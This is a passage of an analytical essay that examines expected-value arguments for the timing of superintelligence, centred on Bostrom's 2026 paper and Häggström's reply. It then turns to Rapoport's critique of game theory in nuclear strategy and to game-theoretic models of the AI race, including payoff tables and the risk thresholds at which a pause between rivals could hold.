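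Bostrom had already worked out the direction of this disagreement in the last part of the 2003 paper, which says that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people should stress speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper supplies detailed figures for a view that Bostrom had described but not adopted, so it does not retract the earlier paper.

The contrast is good evidence that a moral choice about whom to count can decide the result of an expected-value model, but weaker evidence that the choice was hidden. The paper's subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and an early section explains the two views and identifies the one used. The abstract is less clear. When the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in the February 2026 post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the post's only indication of the choice was the phrase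 "person-affecting stance". Readers who don't know the term could easily miss that, in this calculation, extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

### A gamble with everyone's life and the killing of most people

In footnote 21 of the paper, Bostrom explains that *x* can stand for the probability that everyone dies or, more generally, for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that the go/no-go model therefore gives two different plans the same score. Under the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Under the second, somebody kills 97% of people for certain, which is 7.76 billion in a world of 8 billion, so that the other 240 million can live 1,400 years. Both plans give an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is better than 40.

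The reader argued that the gamble is worse than the killing for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the killing leaves survivors who can have descendants and the gamble probably leaves nobody. The reader concluded that, since the killing is plainly horrible, nobody should accept the gamble either.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Under the later models, launching would be optimal at lower risks. But the comparison also applies at those risks. In the basic timing model, launching at a 19% risk gets the same score as killing about 1.5 billion people to extend the lives of the rest.

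Some of the paper's refinements don't distinguish the two plans. If a lottery chooses the victims in the second plan, each person has a 97% chance of dying and a 3% chance of living 1,400 years under either plan. Letting extra years count for less changes the value of those fates by the same amount in both plans. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't distinguish the plans either if it weights each person's fate separately and then adds up the results.

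A moral theory can distinguish between the plans only if it includes a premise about something other than each person's separate fate. One such premise is that humanity's survival has value beyond the lives of people who already exist, which makes the gamble worse. Another is that it is bad in itself for some people to do much better than others, which makes the killing worse, because everyone in the gamble shares the same outcome. Bostrom mentions the premise about inequality in reply, and adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same.

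This last point also exposes a gap in the reader's argument. If the second plan is horrible mainly because it involves deliberate killing, then a gamble without deliberate killing might be permissible even if its expected outcome is worse. The comparison is a stronger objection to the model than to the gamble, because it shows that a life-expectancy calculation leaves out several things most people would want to know before choosing.

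### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views on AI, attacked the paper soon after it appeared. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that the analysis counts only people alive today. He calls Bostrom's statement of that limit a "deniability clause", because critics who find the advice reckless can be told that it merely follows from one moral view, while other readers will still take it as advice. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis now and leaving the impersonal half for a future that might never come.

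His second objection would hold even if only existing people counted. The model measures their interests mostly by how long and how well they live, but people also want things that don't affect their own well-being. Häggström, for example, is an existing person who cares about future generations. The paper argues that the effects of concern for others roughly cancel out, because old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who want to hurry for their parents' sake. But that argument considers only people who are already alive, so it leaves out the wish that humanity should continue.

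Häggström guesses that average people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He offers no survey, and the guess could be wrong. On LessWrong, a defender of the paper argued that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and burn cheap fossil fuels despite decades of warnings. This shows that people care more about the present than about the far future, but not that they are indifferent to extinction. As the 10% example shows, a fairly modest concern is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

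Häggström also complains that the paper does not address asking for people's consent, which is a separate issue from what they would gain or lose.

Other readers questioned the model's assumptions about who would benefit. The model gives everyone the 1,400-year life, but one reader suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might get it. In that case average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and even a risk of one in 10,000 would be too high. Another reader pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, since superintelligence might let a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The go/no-go model has no outcome worse than immediate death.

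### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom states most of these limits in the paper. He writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, while granting that even a failed call for one might do some good. In the LessWrong discussion, he said that the person-affecting view was not "the correct stance or the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to work out the parts one at a time. The LessWrong version opens with a request that readers not fixate on the numbers and a remark that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

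This is a good defence against the charge of hiding a premise, but a less convincing one of the paper's practical summary, "Swift to harbor, slow to berth". The phrase is easy to remember and leaves out the advice's assumption that future generations count for nothing. When a LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom agreed it was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing.

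Bostrom's stronger point is that without the calculation, people who call for a pause often describe the risk of building superintelligence in detail but treat waiting as harmless. If superintelligence really could end most disease and ageing, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1-percentage-point change in the risk of extinction changes the expected number of deaths by about 80 million. So if only the lives of existing people matter, and all of them count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A supporter of a pause may well believe that it would, but the calculation requires an estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

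The 62 million is an upper limit, reached by assuming that a successful launch would stop all deaths at once and that no other route to longer lives exists. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to see the launch anyway. One reader fairly objected that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it models safety progress in detail.

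### Large numbers and tiny probabilities

Defenders of expected value as a moral method argue that feelings are a poor guide to large numbers. Two hundred thousand deaths don't feel a hundred times as bad as two thousand, but each of the extra victims has as much to lose as any of the others. One of the method's best-known defenders is Yudkowsky, who wants a ban on superintelligence, which Bostrom's model often favours launching early. In *Circular Altruism* (2008), Yudkowsky compares saving 400 lives for certain with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Many people prefer the certain rescue, but many switch when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 90% chance that nobody dies. Yudkowsky argues that the lives at stake are the same under both descriptions, so people should multiply lives by probability and choose the gamble, which saves an expected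 450.

Another argument for that answer doesn't depend on adding up lives. Suppose 500 people are in danger and nobody knows which 400 the certain rescue would reach. Each person has an 80% chance of surviving under the certain rescue and a 90% chance under the gamble. If they cared only about their own survival, all 500 would want the rescuer to gamble, so a rescuer who refuses lowers everyone's chance of survival for the sake of feeling certain.

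This argument works best where the people who bear the risk also stand to gain, and where they have no strong preference about whether they live or die together. Launching superintelligence meets these conditions only in part. Future generations would bear the loss if humanity died out, and many people think that if only 500 people were left on Earth, the death of all of them would be more than five times as bad as the death of 100.

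Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake also causes problems. By the arithmetic in Bostrom's 2013 paper, a policy that killed a million people for certain and cut the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would do at least a hundred times more good than harm. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so anyone who wanted to justify such a policy could just assert it. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote of being "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take the 2013 figure literally as a guide to policy, and now says the same of the 2026 paper.

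Yudkowsky called an extreme version of the problem "Pascal's mugging." A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

Current arguments about AI don't generally depend on tiny probabilities. Musk, Amodei and Hinton all put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is serious even without assuming an astronomically large future. But the go/no-go model has the same problem with tiny chances of success. If a successful launch would give people a million years of life instead of the 1,400 the model assumes, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 99.996%. At a billion years, the model implies that people should accept an even smaller chance of survival.

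When a LessWrong reader raised this, Bostrom answered that the fuller models avoid the problem because they include discounting and let extra years count for less. Discounting does avoid it. At a 3% rate, even an endless life has a discounted value of only about 33 years, so the threshold in the go/no-go model cannot exceed about 45%. But discounting creates a problem for anyone who also cares about future generations. Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians commonly think it wrong to count well-being for less because it comes later. At 3% a year, one life today would outweigh several trillion lives a thousand years from now, which would eliminate the impersonal case for putting safety far ahead of speed.

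## Rapoport's case against strategic game theory and the strategists' replies

An expected-value model treats danger as a matter of chance. In a nuclear crisis, much of the danger comes from another government making its own calculations, so strategists turned to game theory. Anatol Rapoport, one of their most thorough critics, was himself an expert in game theory. He published *Fights, Games, and Debates* in 1960 and several later books on the mathematics of conflict. According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, readers who had forgotten their algebra could hardly find a gentler introduction to the subject.

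Rapoport (1964), in *Strategy and Conscience*, accused the strategists of treating the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union as zero-sum, although the two countries had interests in common. He doubted that anyone could measure the outcomes of such a conflict in the way game theory requires. He thought that a "rationality" that ignores what people feel about killing is defective, however consistent. He also suspected that the theory contains moral assumptions despite looking neutral. He was prepared to believe that the strategists had decent feelings in private life, but he objected to how they reasoned at work.

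### Game theory in peace research

Rapoport belonged to a group of peace researchers who used the same mathematics as the strategists. The University of Michigan's Center for Research on Conflict Resolution sponsored his book. The economist Kenneth Boulding helped found the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which in 1957 devoted a whole issue to Rapoport's essay on Lewis Richardson. Richardson had tried in the 1930s to describe the causes of war with equations. Tomas Rangil (2006) attributes the work of this period to two interests, promoting peace and applying a scientific outlook to international relations.

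Rangil compares Boulding and Rapoport with Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist who became the best-known game theorist among the nuclear strategists. All three thought the theory, as Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann first set it out, had too little psychology and sociology to describe how people behave in a conflict. According to Rangil, they changed it in different ways partly because they felt differently about the militarisation of American society and were not equally committed to peace. This is some evidence that using payoff tables doesn't give everyone the same moral outlook, but it is limited because people who already cared about peace chose to go into peace research.

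Rapoport also ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of students played for money without communicating. If both cooperated, both won money from the experimenter, and if both defected, both lost money of their own. If only one defected, that player won money and the other lost money. Over 300 rounds, more than half of the pairs of men settled into steady cooperation. Some players kept cooperating for a while although the other player kept defecting. These "martyrs" sometimes got the other player to cooperate, but they failed about two and a half times as often as they succeeded.

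The experiments are weaker evidence about a decision that people face only once. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $3 a round, mutual defection pays $2, and defecting against a cooperator pays $4. A player who defects gains an extra $1 in that round, then loses $1 in every later round if the other player stops cooperating. A selfish player with many rounds to go therefore has a good reason to cooperate, but two governments deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack may get only one round.

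### Whether strategists thought the conflict was zero-sum

The mathematics of zero-sum games assumes that each player always makes the best move and cares nothing for what happens to the other. The reviewer of Rapoport's books allowed that an all-out war for survival might resemble this, but thought it a travesty to describe peacetime relations that way.

The charge is wrong about Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) wrote that pure conflict is "a special case" that would arise only in a war of complete extermination. Most interesting international conflicts are "variable-sum", because some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. Winning, in Schelling's sense, means doing well by one's own values, and a country can often do that by bargaining or by avoiding a fight. He compared war to a strike, which workers don't win by bankrupting their employer and which may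 succeed best if it never takes place.

In a preface written in 1980, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who had been a prominent Marxist economist in the 1930s. Strachey confessed that until he read Schelling's book he had not understood that a conflict could be inherently non-zero-sum. He had known that enemies might share some interests, but had assumed these were separate from the conflict. Strachey had made the mistake that Rapoport blamed on game theory, and reading a work of game theory corrected it.

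General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, thought more like the strategists in Rapoport's book than the civilian strategist William Kaufmann did. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) describes a 1961 briefing at which Kaufmann tried to persuade Power not to attack Soviet cities at the start of a war. Power replied that "if there are two Americans and one Russian, we win". Kaufmann told him he had better make sure they were a man and a woman. Anyone who cares only about each side's share of the survivors is playing a zero-sum game, since a bigger share for one side means a smaller share for the other.

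Rapoport made a better criticism of Schelling in a review of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He pointed out that no rational argument leads two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma to the outcome that is best for them jointly. They can reach it only through something strategists would call irrational, such as solidarity, trust or a determination to do the right thing whatever happens. He wrote that strategists thought it perfectly proper to take a calculated risk based on bluff or blackmail but had no place in their vocabulary for a risk based on trust.

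This is too strong as a description of game theory in general, since trust can solve a Stag Hunt, but it is correct about a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. It also explains why a theory of common interests can include coercion. Schelling defined strategy as "the exploitation of potential force", and a threat of war works because both sides want to avoid war, just as a blackmailer and a victim have a common interest in the victim's paying.

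In 1964, for example, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and friend of Schelling's, had to plan a bombing campaign that would gradually increase pressure on North Vietnam. He asked Schelling what the United States wanted the North to stop doing, how bombing would make it stop, and how anyone would know that it had. According to Field, they could not answer, though Schelling advised limiting the bombing to three weeks. The campaign went ahead and, if anything, hardened the North's resolve. In *Remembering Hedley*, edited by Bell and Thatcher (2008), the strategic scholar Robert Ayson concludes that Schelling had exaggerated the interests the two sides shared. Rapoport had attributed the opposite error to strategists, but Schelling's error did not make the policy any more humane.

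### Putting numbers on outcomes

A small military example illustrates Rapoport's doubts about measurement. An attacker can strike one of two fuel depots, and the defender can guard only one. The large depot holds 3 units of fuel and the small one holds 1. A strike destroys a depot's fuel unless the depot is guarded.

If the attacker always strikes the large depot, the defender will always guard it. The attacker does better by choosing at random, striking the large depot with probability *a*. If the defender guards the large depot, the attacker destroys 1 × (1 − *a*) units on average. If the defender guards the small one, the attacker destroys 3*a* units on average. The safest value of *a* makes these equal, so 1 − *a* = 3*a* and *a* is one quarter. The attacker should usually strike the small depot, since the defender's best plan is to guard the large one three-quarters of the time.

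If the large depot holds 9 units instead of 3, the attacker should strike it only one time in ten. The advice changes even though the large depot is still the more valuable one, so an analyst needs to know how much more valuable one outcome is than another. Fuel is easy to measure, but to use the same method on a nuclear crisis, an analyst would have to put figures on things like loyalty and prestige. The New York Review of Books warned that the results look so exact that people may forget how rough the figures are.

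Schelling conceded much of this. He wrote that a theory of strategy assumes people calculate their advantages from a consistent set of values, and that the results might be "a caricature" of real behaviour. Later in the book he argued that nobody can work out the principles of success in a mixed-motive game by deduction alone, because how well people do is partly a matter for experiment. Field thinks Schelling and Rapoport held fairly similar views on the theory's limits.

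Rapoport's objection about measurement holds against anyone who claims to calculate the best nuclear strategy, but it has little force against someone who draws a payoff table to explain why two frightened countries might both attack. An analyst needs only the order of the outcomes to solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling mostly used tables in this looser way, to show readers how two governments' interests differed.

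### Feeling, rationality and the enemy's losses

Rapoport thought the strategists were reviving the formal military theory of the eighteenth century, and with it the idea that war is a normal event among civilised nations. In his view, people were excited about game theory largely because they admired "tough-mindedness". On this account, the mathematics appealed to people who already wanted to think about war without emotion and gave them a respectable way to do it, but it did not make anyone callous.

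One of the strategists' two replies was about their own characters. Wohlstetter denied that the work had to make people callous, and War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* says that Schelling always kept a sense of how absurd nuclear strategy was. Critics who compared Schelling to Dr. Strangelove probably did not know that he had advised Kubrick on the film. But Rapoport had already granted that strategists could be decent people.

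The other reply, about the theory, is stronger. Morton Davis, who wrote a popular introduction to game theory, said that players don't look to game theorists for moral principles because "they already have their own". A player who cares about the enemy's people can include that concern in the payoffs.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two nuclear-armed states, each gets 3 if both wait and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose these numbers measure real gains and losses on a scale both states share, and State A values each unit of State B's outcome at *k* units of its own. If B waits, A gets 3 + 3*k* by waiting and 4 + *k* by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 1 + 4*k* by waiting and 2 + 2*k* by attacking. In both cases, waiting is better for A if *k* is more than one half. A state that cares more than half as much about the other side as about itself therefore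 has no reason to attack, and if both states care that much, the dilemma disappears.

So game theory does not require anyone to ignore the enemy's losses. But the calculation also shows where Rapoport's suspicion was justified. An analyst who fills in the table with only each country's own deaths or territory, and treats the result as the rational choice, has set *k* at zero. Readers may take this for a fact about governments or rationality when it is a contested moral choice. The same thing happens if a table for AI companies includes only their profits. Davis's reply is correct about the theorems, but it doesn't excuse the analyst, who has already made a moral choice for the players by writing down their payoffs.

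The sum has its own problems. Standard decision theory doesn't provide a shared scale, so *k* has no exact meaning unless the analyst supplies a scale. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also pointed out that people often regret harming an opponent without doing any less harm. A single payoff cannot distinguish a general who orders an attack with horror from one who orders it with satisfaction. That difference could matter a great deal when somebody has to decide whether to stop the war.

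### How much the strategists relied on game theory

Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* in 1964, and Field finds the review uncharacteristically harsh. Schelling complained that Rapoport had accused all strategists of the same faults, had not separged good theory from bad, and had never asked the people he was criticising what they thought. The first complaint is fair, because the zero-sum charge fits Schelling's own book badly. The last is weak, because strategists who publish their arguments can expect critics to judge them by what they wrote.

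In *Sin and Games in America*, an essay from the same year, Albert Wohlstetter argued instead that strategists had made little use of game theory. Independent evidence supports this. The game theorist Martin Shubik wrote in a review of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* that the book would have been stronger without most of its references to game theory, and he saw "little evidence" that Schelling had used the formal theory. In the 1970s Schelling put a few small payoff tables into an article on arms control, and the journal's editor made him remove them for fear that they would intimidate readers.

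Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave the fullest defence. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) wrote that critics had questioned the validity of the strategists' methods, their usefulness to society and "even their integrity of purpose". He thought some of the attacks were too scurrilous to deserve an answer and others raised important issues.

Bull knew of only one person, Morgenstern, who had claimed that game theory could solve strategic problems. Schelling and a few others had mastered the technique, but they used it to illustrate points they had reached in other ways. Bull called Rapoport's work "wrong-headed but subtle and powerful", but he also criticized the strategists. In an earlier book he had mocked their perfectly rational decision-maker as "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety". In 1967 he complained that Schelling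 had offered only speculation as evidence for the unspoken agreements he saw between Washington and Moscow.

Bull's work on arms control gives some idea of what he valued. He was sceptical of complete disarmament, and in 1961 he argued that a stable balance between the Soviet Union and the West might require large numbers of advanced weapons. He credited Schelling with the most persuasive case for this view. It is a claim about how to prevent war, and someone can hold it out of concern for the people a war would kill, though many peace researchers would have thought it perverse. Bull was not a neutral judge, since he admired Schelling, owed him ideas and had run the British Foreign Office's research unit on arms control. His defence is still useful because he disliked mathematical approaches to international politics and had no reason to exaggerate what game theory could do.

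If Bull and Wohlstetter were right, game theory can't have done much to shape nuclear strategy. Rapoport partly agreed, writing that genuine game theorists made no grand claims for its military value, and that such claims usually came from "the military profession" and "its fringes". But a method can lend authority to conclusions it did not produce, and strategists who accepted game theory's prestige can't easily answer its critics by saying they hardly used it. Green argued that strategists' pronouncements depended on a supposed link to an academic discipline, and Field says that scholars who could claim to be applying game theory to real problems had better careers and received more honours. In the original preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling placed the book within the theory of games.

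### Whether the mathematics favours striking first

Field revived part of Rapoport's case half a century later by arguing that the usual assumptions of game theory support a nuclear first strike. Field says that two governments are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so should both attack, if they are rational and care only about themselves, and if an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate. Von Neumann drew this conclusion about the Soviet Union: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Since no such war took place, Field thinks leaders must have been less rational, or less selfish, than the theory assumes.

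Other people reached von Neumann's conclusion without the mathematics. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any country's capacity to make nuclear weapons unless that country was a firm and trusted ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for preventive war in a speech in 1948. Flood and Dresher did not devise the Prisoner's Dilemma until 1950, so it cannot have persuaded Groves or Russell, though it may have made later advocates of preventive war more confident.

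Von Neumann's argument also depended on a prediction. Suppose a government values continued peace at 0, a successful first strike at 10 and its own devastation at −1,000. Let *r* be the probability that the enemy retaliates. Attacking has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, which is above 0 only if *r* is less than about 1%. A government that expects peace to last should therefore wait, unless it is almost sure that the enemy can't or won't hit back. (If it valued a successful strike at 1,000 instead of 10, the limit would be 50%, which shows how much can depend on a number that nobody knows how to measure.)

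Now let *w* be the probability that waiting ends in an equally devastating attack by the enemy. Waiting is then worth −1,000*w*, and attacking is better if

*r* < (10 + 1,000*w*)/1,010.

If *w* is 50%, the government should attack whenever the chance of retaliation is below about 50%. If *w* is 100%, it should attack unless retaliation is certain. Shortly before his death in 1957, von Neumann told the philosopher Hilary Putnam he was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war. Someone with that belief will find reasons to strike first under almost any payoffs. Von Neumann based it on a judgment about the Soviet Union and human nature, and so far it has been wrong.

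The payoffs leave out the people the first strike would kill. The American war plan for 1962 included a full pre-emptive attack that planners expected to kill 285 million Russians and Chinese, not counting deaths in Eastern Europe or from fallout. Suppose the government counts starting such a war as a loss of 500, half as bad as its own devastation. With *w* at 50%, the highest acceptable chance of retaliation falls from about 50% to about 1%. A purely self-interested government sets this loss at zero, and Rapoport wanted strategists to notice that assumption.

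Wohlstetter tried to change the probabilities. If each side can protect enough of its weapons to hit back after a surprise attack, *r* is high for both, neither has much reason to strike, and *w* falls as well. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, presents this as a rejection of fatalism. Wohlstetter thought that people who wanted to destroy the Russians and people who wanted to disarm at once were both offering "counsels of desperation". Paul Warnke, who had directed arms control under President Carter, saw the work differently, saying that Wohlstetter "believes in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons".

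Protected weapons deter an attack only if the enemy expects the victim to use them. Field argues that a rational and selfish victim would not, because killing millions of Soviet citizens would do nothing for the Americans who were already dead. An enemy who knew this would not be afraid to attack. Field thinks deterrence works because people are prone to take revenge even when they gain nothing by it.

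Zagare disagrees and argues that deterrence can be rational. He ranks the outcomes for two nuclear-armed states, with higher numbers being better, and assumes that the victim of an attack can respond. If A attacks, B will choose war (2) over losing (1). A can foresee this and waits, because it prefers the status quo (3) to war (2). B reasons in the same way. The rankings are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither side attacks, because neither can win before the other responds. If B would rather lose than fight a pointless war, however, A can expect to win and will attack.

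The dispute is therefore partly about whether a preference for hitting back is rational. Field thinks it isn't, because he defines a rational player as one who does only what brings some benefit. But game theorists usually take preferences as given, and by that standard a vengeful government can be perfectly rational. The mathematics supports a first strike when combined with a fear that war is coming, a hope of escaping retaliation and indifference to the enemy's dead, but not on its own. Rapoport was right that such assumptions are easy to overlook, though the theory also lets analysts list them and see what happens when they change.

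The political theorist S. M. Amadae makes a different accusation, that game theory pushed American policy toward planning to fight nuclear wars. The search for believable threats is one way this could happen. If a government would never carry out a threat to destroy the enemy's cities, because its own would be destroyed in return, planners will look for smaller attacks it might order. They then have to work out how to fight a limited nuclear war and end it on good terms.

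Some of the history fits. In the 1950s Brodie and Kaufmann argued that nobody would believe an American threat to answer an invasion of Western Europe with all-out nuclear war. To limit the killing, critics of that threat developed an alternative called counterforce, in which the United States would strike military targets first and spare Soviet cities as long as the Soviets spared American ones. But in 1961, when satellites revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, counterforce became the basis of a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis. Carl Kaysen, who wrote the plan, estimated that only five to thirteen million Americans might die. The government rejected it.

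However, the argument about believable threats needed no mathematics, and it wasn't what won over the Air Force. Its chief of staff, Thomas White, said in 1958 that a preoccupation with "niceties in nuclear warfare" would delight the Kremlin. Two years later he gave counterforce a weak endorsement. Field finds no sign that anyone at RAND had changed White's mind. The Navy was about to deploy missiles on submarines. The submarines were nearly impossible to find, but their missiles were accurate enough only to hit cities, so counterforce gave the Air Force a job that the Navy could not do. McNamara supported counterforce at first, then cooled on it when he saw that the Air Force could use it to justify an almost unlimited demand for weapons. By 1965 he had returned to threatening Soviet cities.

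## The AI race as a game, and who is responsible for it

Von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union partly because he was sure that war would come anyway. People who defend rapid AI development often argue similarly that if they stopped, somebody worse would build superintelligence instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one part, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. He thought a safety treaty was fanciful because any government that took the danger seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty first.

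Politicians and executives have since said much the same. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes two statements from August and September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

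Other developers say they would rather go slower, but their situation sounds like a Prisoner's Dilemma. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it "would be better for the world", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. The AI Daily Brief, a podcast, quotes Amodei's reason for not slowing down alone: "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace".

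### When a pause could hold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on LessWrong in August 2026, argues that this description is wrong for anyone who takes the danger seriously. It considers two sides, A and B, that can each build superintelligence or pause. If the side that gets there first can control its system, it takes *W* from the other side. With probability *q*, it loses control of the system, and each side loses *D*. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning.

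| A's expected payoff | B pauses | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| **A builds** | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If B builds, A does better by building too. The difference is (1 − *q*)*W*, however bad the catastrophe would be. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing, so building is better only if (1 − *q*)*W* is more than *qD*, that is, if

*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

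The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below this threshold and a Stag Hunt above it, where a mutual pause can hold because neither side gains by breaking it.

Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so *W* is 1 and *D* is 9. The threshold is then 10%. At a 5% risk, building while B pauses is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. At a 20% risk, building is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so A has no reason to build if it trusts B to pause. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%.

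The essay was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued earlier in 2026 that deterrence can't work for AGI unless P(doom) is "well north of 50%". Ash wrote that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that making an AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that had paused would have nothing to retaliate with. In the essay's formula, the threshold is 50% only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because when a side is considering breaking a mutual pause, its rival isn't building AGI.

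Ash also worried that the other side might build in secret. The essay's model partly supports this worry, and the essay calls verification and assurance "the hard part". Pausing is better for A only if *p*, the probability that B really pauses, is more than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If *D* is nine times *W*, A must be at least 44% confident that B will really pause when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, 81% confident when it is 12%, and certain when it is 10%. A pause is possible just above that 10% threshold, but a small doubt about the other side would end it.

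Both sides also have to see the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%, Beijing expects to gain by building no matter what Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, will build too. Amodei's and Musk's estimates reach the 10% threshold, but the essay quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying only that the risk is "not zero", and none of the three governs a country.

The essay assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. If racing makes people cut corners, the case for a pause is stronger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 12% with a lone builder and 25% if both sides race. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, A gets −2.25 by joining a race that B has started and about −1.96 by staying out, so A should pause even if B doesn't.

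How *D* compares with *W* is partly a moral question. One reader of the essay commented that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living "approximately forever". In Bostrom's simplest model, success adds 1,360 years to the average life and catastrophe takes away 40. Using those numbers for *W* and *D* gives a threshold of 97%. (People would get Bostrom's gain whichever side won, so it is a reason to want somebody to build superintelligence but not a reason to race.) Counting future generations would make *D* far larger and the threshold close to zero. Two people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma because they count different people.

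### Two models with opposite results

Academic models of the race also lead to conflicting conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if losing control would do enough harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to race.

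In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. In the most competitive version, the loser gets nothing. If the states are evenly matched and fairly sure that the technology is possible, each wins half the time when they make the same choice, and a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time.

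If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) by racing, so pausing is better once *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a state gets 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C* by pausing and 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* by racing, so pausing is better once *C* is above about 9. Both states therefore race if *C* is below about 1.6 and pause if it is above about 9. Between those thresholds, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. When the states are not evenly matched, the leader may pause while the state behind races to catch up. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 6, so pausing becomes the better choice at lower values of *C*.

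These results depend on an unusually attractive kind of pause. In this model, a pausing state can still win, and its system is completely safe if it does. A state might therefore pause while its rival races, because it has an 18% chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe. This sounds more like slow, careful development than a ban. A state that stopped work altogether would have no chance of winning, and the rival's risk would remain.

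Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows growing awareness of the danger more clearly than what governments would give up to avoid it. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

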